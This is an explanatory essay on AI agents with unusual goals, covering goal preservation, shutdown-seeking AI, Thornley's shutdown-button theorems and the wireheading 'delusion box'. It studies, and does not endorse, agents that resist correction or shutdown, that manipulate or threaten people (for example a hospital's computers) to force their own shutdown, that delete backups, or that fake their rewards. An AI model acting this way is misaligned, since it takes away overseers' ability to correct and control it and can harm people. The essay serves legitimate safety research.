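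The result depends on Assumption 8 in the paper, which requires all utility functions and the agent's beliefs to be "modification independent". If two histories contain the same actions in the world and the same percepts, a utility function must give them the same value, even if the agent had different goals in each. Suppose two histories differ only in that the zero-utility agent installs Z at once in the first and never does in the second. Omohundro's function gives the first 10 and the second 0. Assumption 8 requires the same value for both, so it excludes the perverse goal before the proof begins.

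A designer could stop an agent from rewriting itself by having its utility function punish any rewriting. Everitt and colleagues wanted to show that this was unnecessary, and they also thought it would be hard to write a penalty that spared useful changes. They therefore used utility functions that could not punish rewriting. This also ruled out functions that reward it, although they did not have perverse goals in mind.

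The other exceptions fall outside the theorem too. The theorem also requires the agent's beliefs to be modification independent, so what the agent expects to observe cannot depend on its goals. This rules out a rival who backs down on seeing that the agent wants revenge, or someone who offers it a larger share because it has become stubborn. The model ignores the resources needed to store a long utility function. It also leaves out the operator in the ten-step example, because the paper considers changes the agent makes to itself, not changes that someone else reverses.

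The paper's abstract concludes that the possibility of self-modification is "harmless if and only if" the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. This is false without Assumption 8. A realistic agent with Omohundro's utility function would foresee what it would become, judge that future by its current function, and rewrite itself at the first opportunity. So the theorem does not support Omohundro's claim that such goals are irrelevant, although it shows that the goal of changing oneself cannot come from an ordinary goal in an ordinary environment.

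Goal preservation can be a problem for designers. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function. If the utility function is supposed to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent will want to become one that no longer learns.

### The timing problem

The realistic agent keeps its goal because it judges the future by the goal it has now. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. If they are right, an agent could abandon an ordinary goal, such as winning at chess, without being irrational or having a perverse goal.

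Means-rationality is adopting suitable means to one's ends, while ends-rationality is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The argument for basic drives has to rely on means-rationality because it has to apply to agents with almost any goal. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* shows how little means-rationality requires. A madman who intends to start a nuclear war, and knows that he must press a certain button to do so, is coherent if he intends to press it, but this doesn't settle whether he ought to press it.

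Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose interest in the wall overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day and does not press the button. The next day she no longer wants the wall to be blue, so she leaves it half finished. She has not violated means-rationality, because by the time she stops painting, she no longer has the goal. Southan and colleagues call this the timing problem and conclude that she is not irrational at any time.

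Southan defended the argument on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion also titled *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. He claims only that an agent that gave up its goal would not be instrumentally irrational. Keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he does not predict that agents will give up their goals.

The obvious objection is that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button even though she still wants a blue wall and knows she will not get one unless she presses it. The paper calls this the "delay objection". It grants that an agent is usually irrational to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal. It makes an exception when the means is the goal itself, because an agent that still has a goal cannot fail to achieve it by having abandoned it.

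A participant in the LessWrong discussion, who simplified the paper's example of Marian, gave what seems the best reply. An agent can be irrational before it fails, or without ever failing. Means-rationality requires it to take the necessary means to its goal, and keeping the goal is normally one of those means. Marian is already irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal and is rejecting a necessary means to it. Her failure to finish the wall on the second day results from that decision.

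The formula for expected utility supports this reply. Suppose Marian's utility function on the first day gives 1 to a wall that is blue by the end of the second day and 0 to anything else. If she presses the button, she has a 95 per cent chance of finishing, so pressing it has an expected utility of 0.95. Not pressing it has an expected utility of 0. The formula requires her to press it, and it makes no difference that she will not mind the unfinished wall once she has lost interest.

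Southan and colleagues might say that this function misdescribes her goal, and that an unfinished wall should not count against her if she no longer wants it blue. But if that outcome also gets a 1, not pressing the button has an expected utility of 1, which is more than 0.95, so she would be required to give up her goal. The choice would be optional only if the unfinished wall were worth exactly 0.95, which would be a coincidence. Marian could also have no preference between the two futures because she does not compare them at all, but then she has no utility function in Omohundro's sense.

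In the LessWrong discussion, Southan was asked about Ronya, who wants to eat cake whenever someone offers it, gives up this goal on Monday night, and declines a slice on Tuesday. A critic counted Tuesday as a failure by her Monday goal. Southan answered that she fails by "the goal" but never by "her goal". When critics suggested that such an agent would want to switch to goals that are always satisfied, he replied that giving up a goal need not satisfy anything. He claimed only that it does not dissatisfy anything.

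Another participant expressed the difference with two sums. An agent can maximise the expected value of

Σ V₀(s_t)

or of

Σ V_t(s_t)

where s_t is the state of the world at time t, V₀ represents the agent's values today, and V_t represents its values at time t. An agent that maximises the first sum protects its values. An agent that maximises the second would change its values at once to ones that are very easy to satisfy, if it could. This is essentially the hedonistic agent of Theorem 14, and someone in the discussion suggested that the timing problem was a restatement of that theorem. Southan disagreed, since he was not describing hedonistic agents or claiming that any agent would modify itself.

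Several critics thought Southan must be describing an agent that looks only one step ahead. Suppose two actions each produce 10 paperclips now, and one of them also changes the agent's goal from paperclips to cakes. An agent that counts only the paperclips from its next action has no preference between them. An agent that expects to make 10 paperclips on each of ten steps keeps its goal, because that yields 100 paperclips rather than 10. Southan said that how far ahead the agent looks is irrelevant to his argument, and that critics should challenge its account of what it is to have a goal. He defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, while his critics meant something that ranks whole futures, including those in which the agent has lost the goal.

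The disagreement depends on what having a goal means. If it means having a utility function and maximising its expected value, the timing problem does not arise, and Omohundro assumed this kind of agent from the start. The timing problem is a stronger objection to the claim that *every* rational agent has a reason to keep its goals. Someone can intend to do something without having any view about futures in which they no longer intend it, and letting the intention lapse isn't obviously irrational.

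Even then, agents might keep their goals for other reasons. One participant argued that people are likely to build machines that care about their values as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, and that these machines would not want to lose those values. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it concerns the machines people are likely to build, whereas the thesis he was attacking was supposed to hold for minds quite unlike any we know. The paper has so far had little discussion in print. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, cites it in a footnote as an example of resistance to the argument from instrumental convergence, but does not assess it.

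The timing problem does not affect an agent that simply wants a different goal. If Marian loses her goal, the wall stays unfinished, and the dispute is over whether that counts against her. An agent that wants a different goal does what it wanted when it replaces its current one, and it has not failed whether we judge it by its old goal or its new one.

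## Agents that want to be destroyed or switched off

The second agent on Omohundro's list wants to cease to exist, which would also get rid of its goal. But an agent can head for its own destruction without having that as its goal. For example, suppose two robots are on their way to a scrapyard crusher. The first assigns a utility of 1 to every future in which the crusher destroys it and 0 to every other future. The second has a faulty motor and loses a point of utility for every hour it runs. It expects to run for another 100 hours, so carrying on is worth −100 to it, while the crusher is worth 0.

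Suppose two robots are heading toward their own destruction. The first wants destruction as a final goal. The second has a faulty motor that makes it lose points, and it wants destruction only as a way to stop the loss. Destruction is therefore an instrumental goal for the second robot, and any other remedy would do as well. If a mechanic repairs the motor, the second robot turns round and the first keeps going. Omohundro's description fits the first robot. The second has an ordinary goal, and designers could build one like it by accident.

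### Death in agents that learn from rewards

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that a small accident can make an agent want to be destroyed. They study agents whose percepts include a number called the reward, and who try to maximize their total discounted reward. Their main example is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI can learn any environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI.

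AIXI predicts its next percept by weighing up the predictions of many programs. Some programs run forever without producing a percept, and no general method can identify them all. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI gives to the possible percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die:

L = 1 − Σ P(e | h, a)

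Here e runs over the possible percepts, h is the history so far and a is the action. If the agent gives one percept a probability of 0.7 and the only other percept 0.25, it expects to die with probability 0.05. Treating the missing probability as the chance of death makes sense because the agent chooses each action in response to its latest percept, so it can never act again if no percept arrives.

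A more familiar way to represent death is as a state that the agent can enter but never leave, in which it receives the same percept forever, with a reward set by the designer. Martin and colleagues prove that if this reward is zero, the agent behaves just as it would if death were defined as percepts no longer arriving. In both cases, death adds nothing to the agent's total reward. An agent whose percepts stop at death therefore treats death as worth exactly zero, even though nobody specified that value.

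Suppose the chess robot learns from rewards, plays one game per step and wins 60 per cent of its games. Its designer could score a win as 1 and a loss as 0, for an average reward of 0.6 per step, or a win as 0 and a loss as −1, for an average of −0.4. Both systems put a win one point above a loss, so they seem to describe the same goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady reward is worth ten times its value per step, so the robot's expected total is 6 under the first system and −4 under the second.

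| Scoring | Playing forever | Death | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 1, loss 0 | 6 | 0 | Play |
| Win 0, loss −1, and −1 for every step after death | −4 | −10 | Play |
| Win 0, loss −1, and nothing after death | −4 | 0 | Die |

Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, because every option loses the same amount. In the second row, playing is still 6 points better than death. In the third row, the designer subtracted 1 from the rewards for living but not from the zero that stands for death, so the robot gets the highest total by destroying itself.

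The general results apply to an agent that knows its environment and always has at least one action whose value is not zero. If no reward is negative, the agent will not take an action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. When rewards can have either sign, its choice depends on whether the value it expects from staying alive is above or below zero. Subtracting 0.5 from the chess robot's rewards would leave it with an average of 0.1 per step, so it would go on playing.

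Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can build may behave differently. A designer who notices the problem can also avoid it by adding an explicit death state and choosing its reward. But the example weakens Omohundro's argument from purpose, much as the hedonistic chess agent did. The designer wanted a robot that wins at chess and chose a scoring system that ranks wins above losses.

An agent that doesn't know its environment also has trouble learning how dangerous it is. Suppose it gives equal probability to a safe world and to one in which it has a 10 per cent chance of dying at every step, and it then survives 20 steps. The chance of this in the dangerous world is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, so the probability of the dangerous world falls from 50 to about 11 per cent. No experience could raise it again, because only dying would be evidence for the dangerous world and the agent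 can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying, given the actions it takes, goes to zero in the long run even if the risk is real.

This need not convince AIXI that it is immortal. If it has always kept away from a cliff, it learns nothing from its survival about what would happen if it jumped.

An agent that wants to die can draw the wrong lesson from a failed attempt. Suppose it thinks a method is equally likely to have a 90 per cent success rate or a zero success rate. After one failure, its probability for the 90 per cent rate drops to 9 per cent. If the method does have that rate, one agent in ten would survive its first attempt and wrongly conclude that the method probably never works. It might then spend its effort on a less effective method.

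### The nearest exit

The effect of negative rewards does not depend on AIXI's peculiarities. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, contains a standard example. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid four squares wide and three high, with one square blocked. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square below it is an exit worth −1. Reaching either exit ends the game. Each move has an 80 per cent chance of going in the intended direction and a 10 per cent chance of slipping to each side. If the agent hits a wall, it stays where it is.

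Every step on an ordinary square also carries the same reward. At −0.04 per step, the agent has a reason to hurry to the good exit but will still take a detour to avoid slipping into the bad one. If the penalty is very close to zero, it takes no risks, and on some squares it repeatedly walks into a wall until it slips in a safe direction. If the reward per step is positive, it stays away from both exits forever. But if the penalty per step is large enough, the agent "heads straight for the nearest exit", even when that exit is worth −1.

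We can see why from the square just left of the bad exit, which is one move from the bad exit and two from the good one (up, then right). If moves never slipped, going to the good exit would take one extra step and earn 2 more points, so the agent would choose the bad exit if it lost more than 2 points per step. Slips reduce the loss per step needed to make the bad exit the better choice, because the longer route may take extra steps or end at the bad exit anyway. The chapter puts the threshold at a reward of −1.6284 per step, although solving its equations gives about −1.65.

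The agent in the grid does not value the bad exit for its own sake. If the designer reduces the penalty per step to 0.04, the same agent goes back to looking for the good exit. A small penalty per step is a sensible way to make an agent work quickly, but the size of the penalty alone determines whether the agent hurries to its goal or gives up on it.

### Why an agent that wants destruction might wait

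The robot that values destruction for its own sake has no use for survival or resources if it can destroy itself instantly and with certainty. But suppose it gets only one attempt, because if it fails, the owner will repair it and keep it under guard. An attempt now would destroy it permanently with probability 0.9. If it first spends a step finding and deleting its backup copies, the probability rises to 0.99.

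Permanent destruction is worth 1 to the robot, discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. Acting now has an expected utility of 0.9, and waiting has an expected utility of 0.99γ. The robot waits if

γ > 0.9 / 0.99 ≈ 0.91

A second step of preparation might raise the probability to 0.999. That step is worth taking only if γ is more than about 0.991, so a less patient robot would stop after the first. A robot that didn't discount would keep preparing as long as its chances improved.

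While it prepares, the robot has some of the basic drives. It needs computing power and access to the places where the copies are, and it has to avoid being suspended or losing its goal. If there is a probability q that the owner removes the goal during the preparation step, waiting is worth 0.99γ(1 − q). With γ = 0.98, this is more than 0.9 only if q is below about 7 per cent. If the risk is higher, the robot should act at once, unless it can stop the owner from interfering.

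The chess robot tries to avoid both a power cut and a fire that would destroy it and all its copies. But this robot welcomes the fire and tries to avoid only the power cut, because someone will restore the power.

### Shutdown-seeking AI

Martin and colleagues suggested that designers might deliberately give an agent a reason to destroy itself. The agent would do so once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself until it became dangerous. They called this a "tripwire" and noted that it would be hard to find a safe way for the agent to destroy itself.

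*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson 2024) proposes building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. To make such a system useful, its designers would block shutdown until it has done some work. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer the system access in return for completing tasks. If the system learned to break codes, it would open the safe and switch itself off. Its owners would then know that it had a dangerous ability, and it would not have used that ability for anything else.

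The other barriers follow the same pattern. If designers worry that the system will get onto the internet, they can put the shutdown instructions on a website. If they fear that a robot will escape from a locked room, they can put the shutdown button outside the door. To detect disobedience, they can order the system not to shut down, so that it can reach its goal only by disobeying.

Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to specify as a goal than human flourishing, or anything else people ultimately care about. A designer could define shutdown as computer usage below some threshold, and reward the system in training whenever it presses a shutdown button. They admit that the system might come to value pressing the button rather than shutting down, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it. As a possible remedy, they mention the negative rewards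 that Martin and colleagues studied.

They also think the goal of being shut down avoids a problem they call entrenchment. Suppose an AI system wants to make at least 1,000 paperclips. It makes a million and is 99.999 per cent sure that it has succeeded, but it can always raise that probability a little by counting again or making more. If nothing else matters to it, it will keep using resources that people need. A system that has shut down can't do this. A system also can't easily be wrong about having shut down, since any system thinking about the question is still running.

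A system could still entrench itself before attempting shutdown, as the robot that deletes its copies does. Goldstein and Robinson discuss a system that considers disempowering humanity first because it fears it will fail to shut down and never get another chance. They reply that people would probably fight back, so a reasonable attempt at shutdown would be more reliable, and that people who noticed the plan could let the system shut down. The first reply depends on how likely people are to interfere. In the example above, preparation is a mistake for the patient robot only if that risk is more than about 7 per cent, and a system powerful enough to make the risk small would still prefer to prepare.

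The system's behaviour also depends on what it counts as shutting down. A system that wanted to shut down as many times as possible would have to keep getting itself restarted. One that wanted only a temporary shutdown might set up defences against being permanently disabled while it was off. If it regarded all similar systems as parts of itself, it might try to destroy the world to make sure every part was gone.

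The main objection, made by Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015, is that an agent that wants to be shut down will manipulate people into shutting it down. Suppose an owner promises to shut a system down after it produces enough cute pictures of animals. The system might find it quicker to produce disturbing pictures until the owner shuts it down. If it can hack, it might threaten or attack people for the same reason. The system is then either unsafe, because of the harm it does to get shut down, or useless, because people keep having to turn it off.

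Goldstein and Robinson treat this as a problem in designing the barriers. If the system misbehaves and its owners shut it down, the owners can change the barriers and try again. They could also make misbehaviour a slow route to shutdown. In Goldstein and Robinson's version, the owners respond to misbehaviour by cutting the system's computing power until it is nearly off and can no longer manipulate anyone.

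Suppose the picture-making system has a discount factor of 0.95 and would earn its shutdown after 10 steps of honest work. Honest work is then worth 0.95^10, or about 0.60. If disturbing pictures get the system switched off after 2 steps, they are worth about 0.90, so it produces them. If they instead lead to 20 steps of near-shutdown before full shutdown, they are worth about 0.36, and honest work is better.

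This is a good answer for a system whose owners control its computing power and whose misbehaviour does little damage. It is less convincing for a system that can threaten a hospital's computers from machines its owners can't reach. The owners can't slow it down, and the quickest way to end the attack is to give it what it wants. A first failure of that kind might also do so much harm that the chance to try again would be no comfort. Goldstein and Robinson accept that effective barriers may be impossible for a superintelligent system, but they doubt that this would be easy to show. As a fallback, they suggest using shutdown-seeking systems only to test the development process and giving deployed systems other goals, but the deployed systems would then lack the tripwire.

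A shutdown-seeking system might also build other systems to help it finish its work, and those might not want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that it would worry about its helpers getting the wrong goal, just as human designers do, and so would have the same reasons to make them safe. But unlike human designers, who have to live with what they build, a system that cares only about its own shutdown has no reason to care what its helpers do once it is off.

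Goldstein and Robinson concede that their system may resist attempts to remove its goal, so it keeps at least one of the basic drives. Their proposal also conflicts with Omohundro's claim that perverse goals are irrelevant to practical technology, because it uses such a goal for a practical purpose.

### Thornley's theorem about the shutdown button

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would neither resist shutdown nor seek it. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that agents meeting some modest-looking conditions will tend to do one or the other.

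Thornley considers an agent in what he calls a shutdown-influencing state, where it has three available actions. *Leave* means leaving the shutdown button alone, in which case the agent thinks someone will press it with probability g. *Prevent* lowers that probability to f, and *Cause* raises it to h. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down immediately. The actions affect only the chance of shutdown, not how good or bad either outcome would be.

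The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible futures with the probability that the agent gives to each. There are six conditions:

- *Option Set Independence*: the agent's preference between two lotteries stays the same whatever other lotteries are available.
- *Backward Induction*: the agent predicts what it would do or get at the next step after each action, and uses these predictions to evaluate its present actions.
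- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: the agent is indifferent between futures that differ only in whether it left the button alone or tried to influence it.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: if the agent is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, it does not care how probability is divided between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
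- *Better Chances*: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

If an agent satisfies all six conditions and prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, it will reliably choose *Prevent*. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably choose *Cause*.

Suppose the chance of shutdown is 0.1 under *Prevent*, 0.5 under *Leave* and 0.9 under *Cause*. If an agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, *Prevent* is worth 9.4, *Leave* 7 and *Cause* 4.6, so it prefers *Prevent*. If we swap the two values, *Cause* is worth 9.4 and *Prevent* 4.6, so it prefers *Cause*. The theorem is more general than this example because its conditions do not require the agent to have a utility function. Under Backward Induction, the agent can treat its actions as giving different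 probabilities of the same two results, and under Better Chances it chooses the action most likely to lead to the result it prefers.

The theorem applies in the same way to agents that avoid shutdown and agents that seek it, and it does not depend on why an agent prefers to be off. The robot with the faulty motor and the robot that values destruction for its own sake would both choose *Cause*.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that has no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem shows that a useful agent would rarely lack one. Suppose an agent can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short future or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer among futures of the same length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short future and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 4 facts in a short future to 2 in a long one, because it prefers 4 to 3. Each long future can therefore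 tie with at most one short future. At most 6 of the 36 possible pairs are ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a preference about when it shuts down.

This result again requires Transitivity and Option Set Independence, plus a condition called Completeness. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them, in which case the slightest improvement to one would make the agent prefer it. People often seem to lack complete preferences. Someone who can't choose between two careers may still be unable to choose when one offers an extra ten pounds a year. Thornley thinks that training agents to have such gaps in their preferences might keep them from interfering with the button.

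Thornley's third theorem suggests that an agent will sometimes interfere with the button even when doing so takes time and effort, as it would in practice. Suppose the agent would rather discover 5 facts today and 8 tomorrow than 6 on each day. Suppose it also prefers 6 on each day to 6 today and shutdown tomorrow. By Transitivity, it prefers the first option to the last, so it would give up a fact today to be running tomorrow. An agent that preferred shutdown could likewise give up a fact today to bring it about. A more patient agent will sacrifice more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

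Indifference to manipulating the button might be the easiest condition for designers to change. They could try to train the agent to dislike manipulating it. Thornley doubts this would give much assurance, because manipulation can take many forms and nobody can yet check whether the dislike is general and strong enough.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad does not dispute the proof of Thornley's theorem, but he asks whether the theorem supports the claim that AI systems would be hard to shut down when they are about to cause a catastrophe. His main objection to the theorem is that it describes what an agent would do if nobody had asked it to shut down. He also doubts the informal argument that most goals give an agent a reason to preserve itself.

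His example is a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but drops it when its owner says "drop it". The dog has an unconditional preference for eating and a conditional preference for not eating if told not to. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier stage to Thornley's model, in which a human may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button.

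The request may change what the agent believes. Suppose it again values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4. An urgent request convinces it that there is a 10 per cent chance that staying on will lead to a disaster worth −100. Staying on is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, so the agent prefers to shut down, and Thornley's theorem implies that it will now choose *Cause*. Like the robot with the faulty motor, it wants to shut down only because staying on looks worse.

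An agent may also care about respecting requests. It could be indifferent to interfering with the button until someone asks it to stop, and then object to interfering. Such an agent would violate one of Thornley's six conditions, so the theorem would not apply to it.

Both replies assume that the agent shares some human concerns. If an agent cares only about how many facts it discovers, it may infer from a request to shut down that people are alarmed, but their alarm has no bearing on the number of facts. It would still prefer to stay on, and would know from the request that someone was about to press the button. Thorstad recognises that his opponents could say this, but answers that they would have to argue for it. He says the difficulty of making agents do everything people want does not show that agents will ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe, and gives the example of his dog, which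 does not always obey him but will not eat him.

The conditional reply works less well for an agent whose final goal is to be shut down. If its owner asks it to keep running, it has no reason to comply unless it also cares about the owner's wishes or expects that complying will make shutdown easier later. Goldstein and Robinson's barriers are meant to provide the second reason.

Thorstad's objection about lost performance concerns a solution to the shutdown problem rather than the theorem. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds, where they could make the game last longer by stepping on a button that delayed shutdown. The training rewarded them for collecting coins efficiently in whatever time they had, and for choosing at random between a short game and a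 long one. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up coins it could easily have had. If a short game yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100, an ordinary agent always chooses the long game. An agent that picks each length half the time averages 50.5 coins. Cullen and colleagues would still count it as fully useful, because they compare its total in each game with the best possible total for a game of that length. The loss grows without limit as the long game becomes more valuable. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, but forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

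Cullen and colleagues know that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. The loss occurs only when the agent can influence how long it runs. If only its owners decide when the game ends, an agent trained this way collects as many coins as any other.

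## Agents that want to waste resources or to be wrong

A robot that wants to be destroyed may gather resources first if they improve its chances of being destroyed. Some agents that want to use up their resources would also want more of them, depending on how their utility functions measure waste, though the reason is less obvious.

### Two ways to burn a store

An agent might have 10 units of a resource that doubles every period. It can burn the whole store now or after one, two or three periods, and its working life ends after the third. One possible utility function counts the units it burns. Another counts the number of these four moments at which the store is empty, including the moment of burning.

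| When it burns the store | Units burned | Moments with an empty store |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 4 |
| After one period | 20 | 3 |
| After two periods | 40 | 2 |
| After three periods | 80 | 1 |

The agent that wants to burn as many units as possible waits three periods and then burns 80. Burning some earlier would lower the total, because each unit burned at the start would have become eight by the end. The agent that wants an empty store burns all 10 units at once. Neither agent burns units to gain something else, unlike an animal that uses up energy on a display.

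Until the last period, the agent that counts units behaves like a careful investor. Suppose thieves have a 60 per cent chance of emptying the store in each period. Waiting one period would leave the agent an expected 0.4 × 20 = 8 units to burn, so it burns its 10 units now. But if 3 units will buy a lock that keeps thieves out, the other 7 will grow to 56, so it buys the lock. It therefore has the usual drives to acquire and protect resources, unlike the agent that wants an empty store, which would let the thieves in.

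Omohundro's argument for the drive to acquire assumes that extra resources never make an agent worse off, since it can always leave them unused. That assumption fails for an agent that wants an empty store, because an unused surplus is what it is trying to avoid. Even this agent may want tools. If its store holds ten crates and gains no more, carrying them to a bonfire at one per period takes ten periods. If it can instead build a furnace in two periods and burn everything in the third, it will build the furnace, unless the furnace counts as part of the store.

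If the agent that counts units lives forever and its store never stops doubling, it has no best time to burn, because waiting one more period always doubles the amount. An agent that always waits burns nothing. This comes close to strict self-defeat, but the wish to burn is not the cause, since an agent that wanted to give as much as possible to charity would have the same problem. Real stores stop doubling at some point, and the agent burns its store once waiting no longer adds enough to justify the risk.

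### Choosing a false belief

An agent that wants to be wrong about the world needs a measure of how wrong it is. Call the probability it gives to a claim its credence, and score a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. A standard measure is the squared difference between credence and score, known as the Brier score. If the agent is 90 per cent sure of a claim, its expected error from adopting a credence c is

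0.9 × (1 − c)² + 0.1 × c²

If the agent keeps its credence of 0.9, its expected error is 0.09. Moving to 0.5 raises the expected error to 0.25, and moving to 0 raises it to 0.90. Since the agent wants to be wrong, it does best by becoming certain that the claim is false.

An agent that wants to be wrong needs an accurate belief in order to choose a false one. If it is only 60 per cent sure that a claim is true, adopting a credence of 0 gives an expected error of just 0.60. It therefore has a reason to investigate the claim carefully before it decides to believe the opposite.

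But one switch does not satisfy an agent that wants to be wrong, because it always thinks its present credence is the worst it could have. This is because squared error is a strictly proper measure, which means that an agent always expects the smallest error from the credence it already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* notes that philosophers now most commonly assume measures of this kind. Under such a measure, an agent that wants to be accurate can be content with its credences until new evidence arrives.

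| Step | Present credence | Expected error if it keeps this credence | Best alternative | Expected error of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After the first switch, the agent is certain that the claim is false, so it thinks it is right and switches to being certain that the claim is true. It then thinks it is right again and switches back. Whether or not the claim is true, the agent is wrong only half the time. This cycle is an illustration, not a published result. It differs from the cycle of the driver with circular preferences because the agent's preferences never conflict and only its belief changes.

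A fixed penalty for each switch would not make the agent stop after the first one. The first switch raises its expected error by 0.81 per step, and every later switch raises it by 1, so any penalty large enough to prevent the second switch would also prevent the first.

An agent that plans ahead could stop the cycle. At a credence of 0.9, it can compare the total expected error of three plans over the next ten steps. Keeping its credence gives 0.9, cycling gives 5, and adopting 0 and staying there gives 9. Since it wants to be wrong, it should adopt 0 and disable its ability to rewrite its beliefs before it changes its mind. This resembles the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, which judges its future by its current utility function, although their model covers changes to policies and utility functions but not beliefs. The agent would also have to erase its evidence, because it would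 return to 0.9 if it kept its notes and worked through them again.

An agent that wants to be wrong but cannot rewrite its beliefs at all can instead refuse information. *More on strong open-mindedness* (Pruss 2026) describes it as well known that a proper measure never requires an agent to reject free information, but wanting to be wrong can give an agent a reason to do so. Suppose someone offers the agent a free test that always gives the right answer. If the agent has to believe the result, the test lowers its expected error from 0.09 to 0, so it refuses. If it can choose its beliefs, the test raises the highest expected error it can achieve from 0.90 to 1, so it accepts the test and believes the opposite of the result.

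Being wrong also makes it harder for the agent to get whatever else it wants. The philosopher Levinstein shows that, under some natural assumptions, the losses an agent can expect from acting on a credence are a proper measure of that credence's inaccuracy. For example, an agent with credence c in a claim is offered a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. The ticket's price is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the agent buys it whenever the price is below c. Compared with someone who knows the truth, the agent loses an average of (1 − c)²/2 if the claim is true and c²/2 if it is false, which is half the squared error in each case.

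An agent that lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0 raises its expected loss per ticket from 0.045 to 0.45, calculated with the original probability. If it needs money or has to avoid falling off cliffs, it should choose to be wrong about things it will never act on, such as the weather on a distant planet.

### The delusion box

An agent that cares only about its inputs can lose touch with the world without wanting to be wrong. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied agents that can control what they observe. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. The box can change each observation before the agent receives it. At first it passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can rewrite the box's program to receive any observation it likes.

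They compared four agents that differ in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its latest observation | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observing, once, that it has reached its goal, preferably soon | Yes, if faking the observations is quicker than reaching the goal |
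| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to produce an easily predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out many possible worlds | Not consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent, if it expects an average reward of r per step without the box, will use the box only once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r). For a chess robot with an average reward of 0.6, this threshold is about 71 per cent. The formula favours honest play, since it assumes that the robot would get the maximum reward in any world without a box.

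The goal-seeking agent needs less confidence that the box exists, because it halves the value of its goal for every step of delay. If faking success takes 2 steps and achieving it takes 5, the agent will use the box if it gives the box's existence a probability above 2^(2−5), or one in eight. The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for observations that it wrote itself, because it learns nothing from them about the world outside the box. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them.

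The three agents that use the box can do so without believing anything false. The reinforcement-learning agent can know that it programmed the box, and it still receives all other information from the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents lose that information, because they have to replace their observations with ones of their own making. An agent that wanted to be wrong would gain little from the box unless it forgot switching it on, since otherwise it would know not to trust what it saw.

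The agents that use the box can still have strong basic drives. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the reinforcement-learning agent either keeps its code or turns into a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and gets no reward. With the box set to the maximum reward, the agent loses reward only if it loses its code, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. The goal-seeking agent might make itself safe before using the box, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it needs to watch the world for danger but doing so leads to prediction errors.

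In 2012, Omohundro was more optimistic. He expected systems to protect themselves against counterfeit signals and "wireheading", a term from experiments in which rats neglected food to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. Whether an agent protects itself depends on what its utility function assigns utilities to. In Omohundro's own formula that year, the function assigned them to sequences of sensations, which gives an agent a reason to use the box. He added that when people design a system for a task, it is often more natural to define utility over states of the world.

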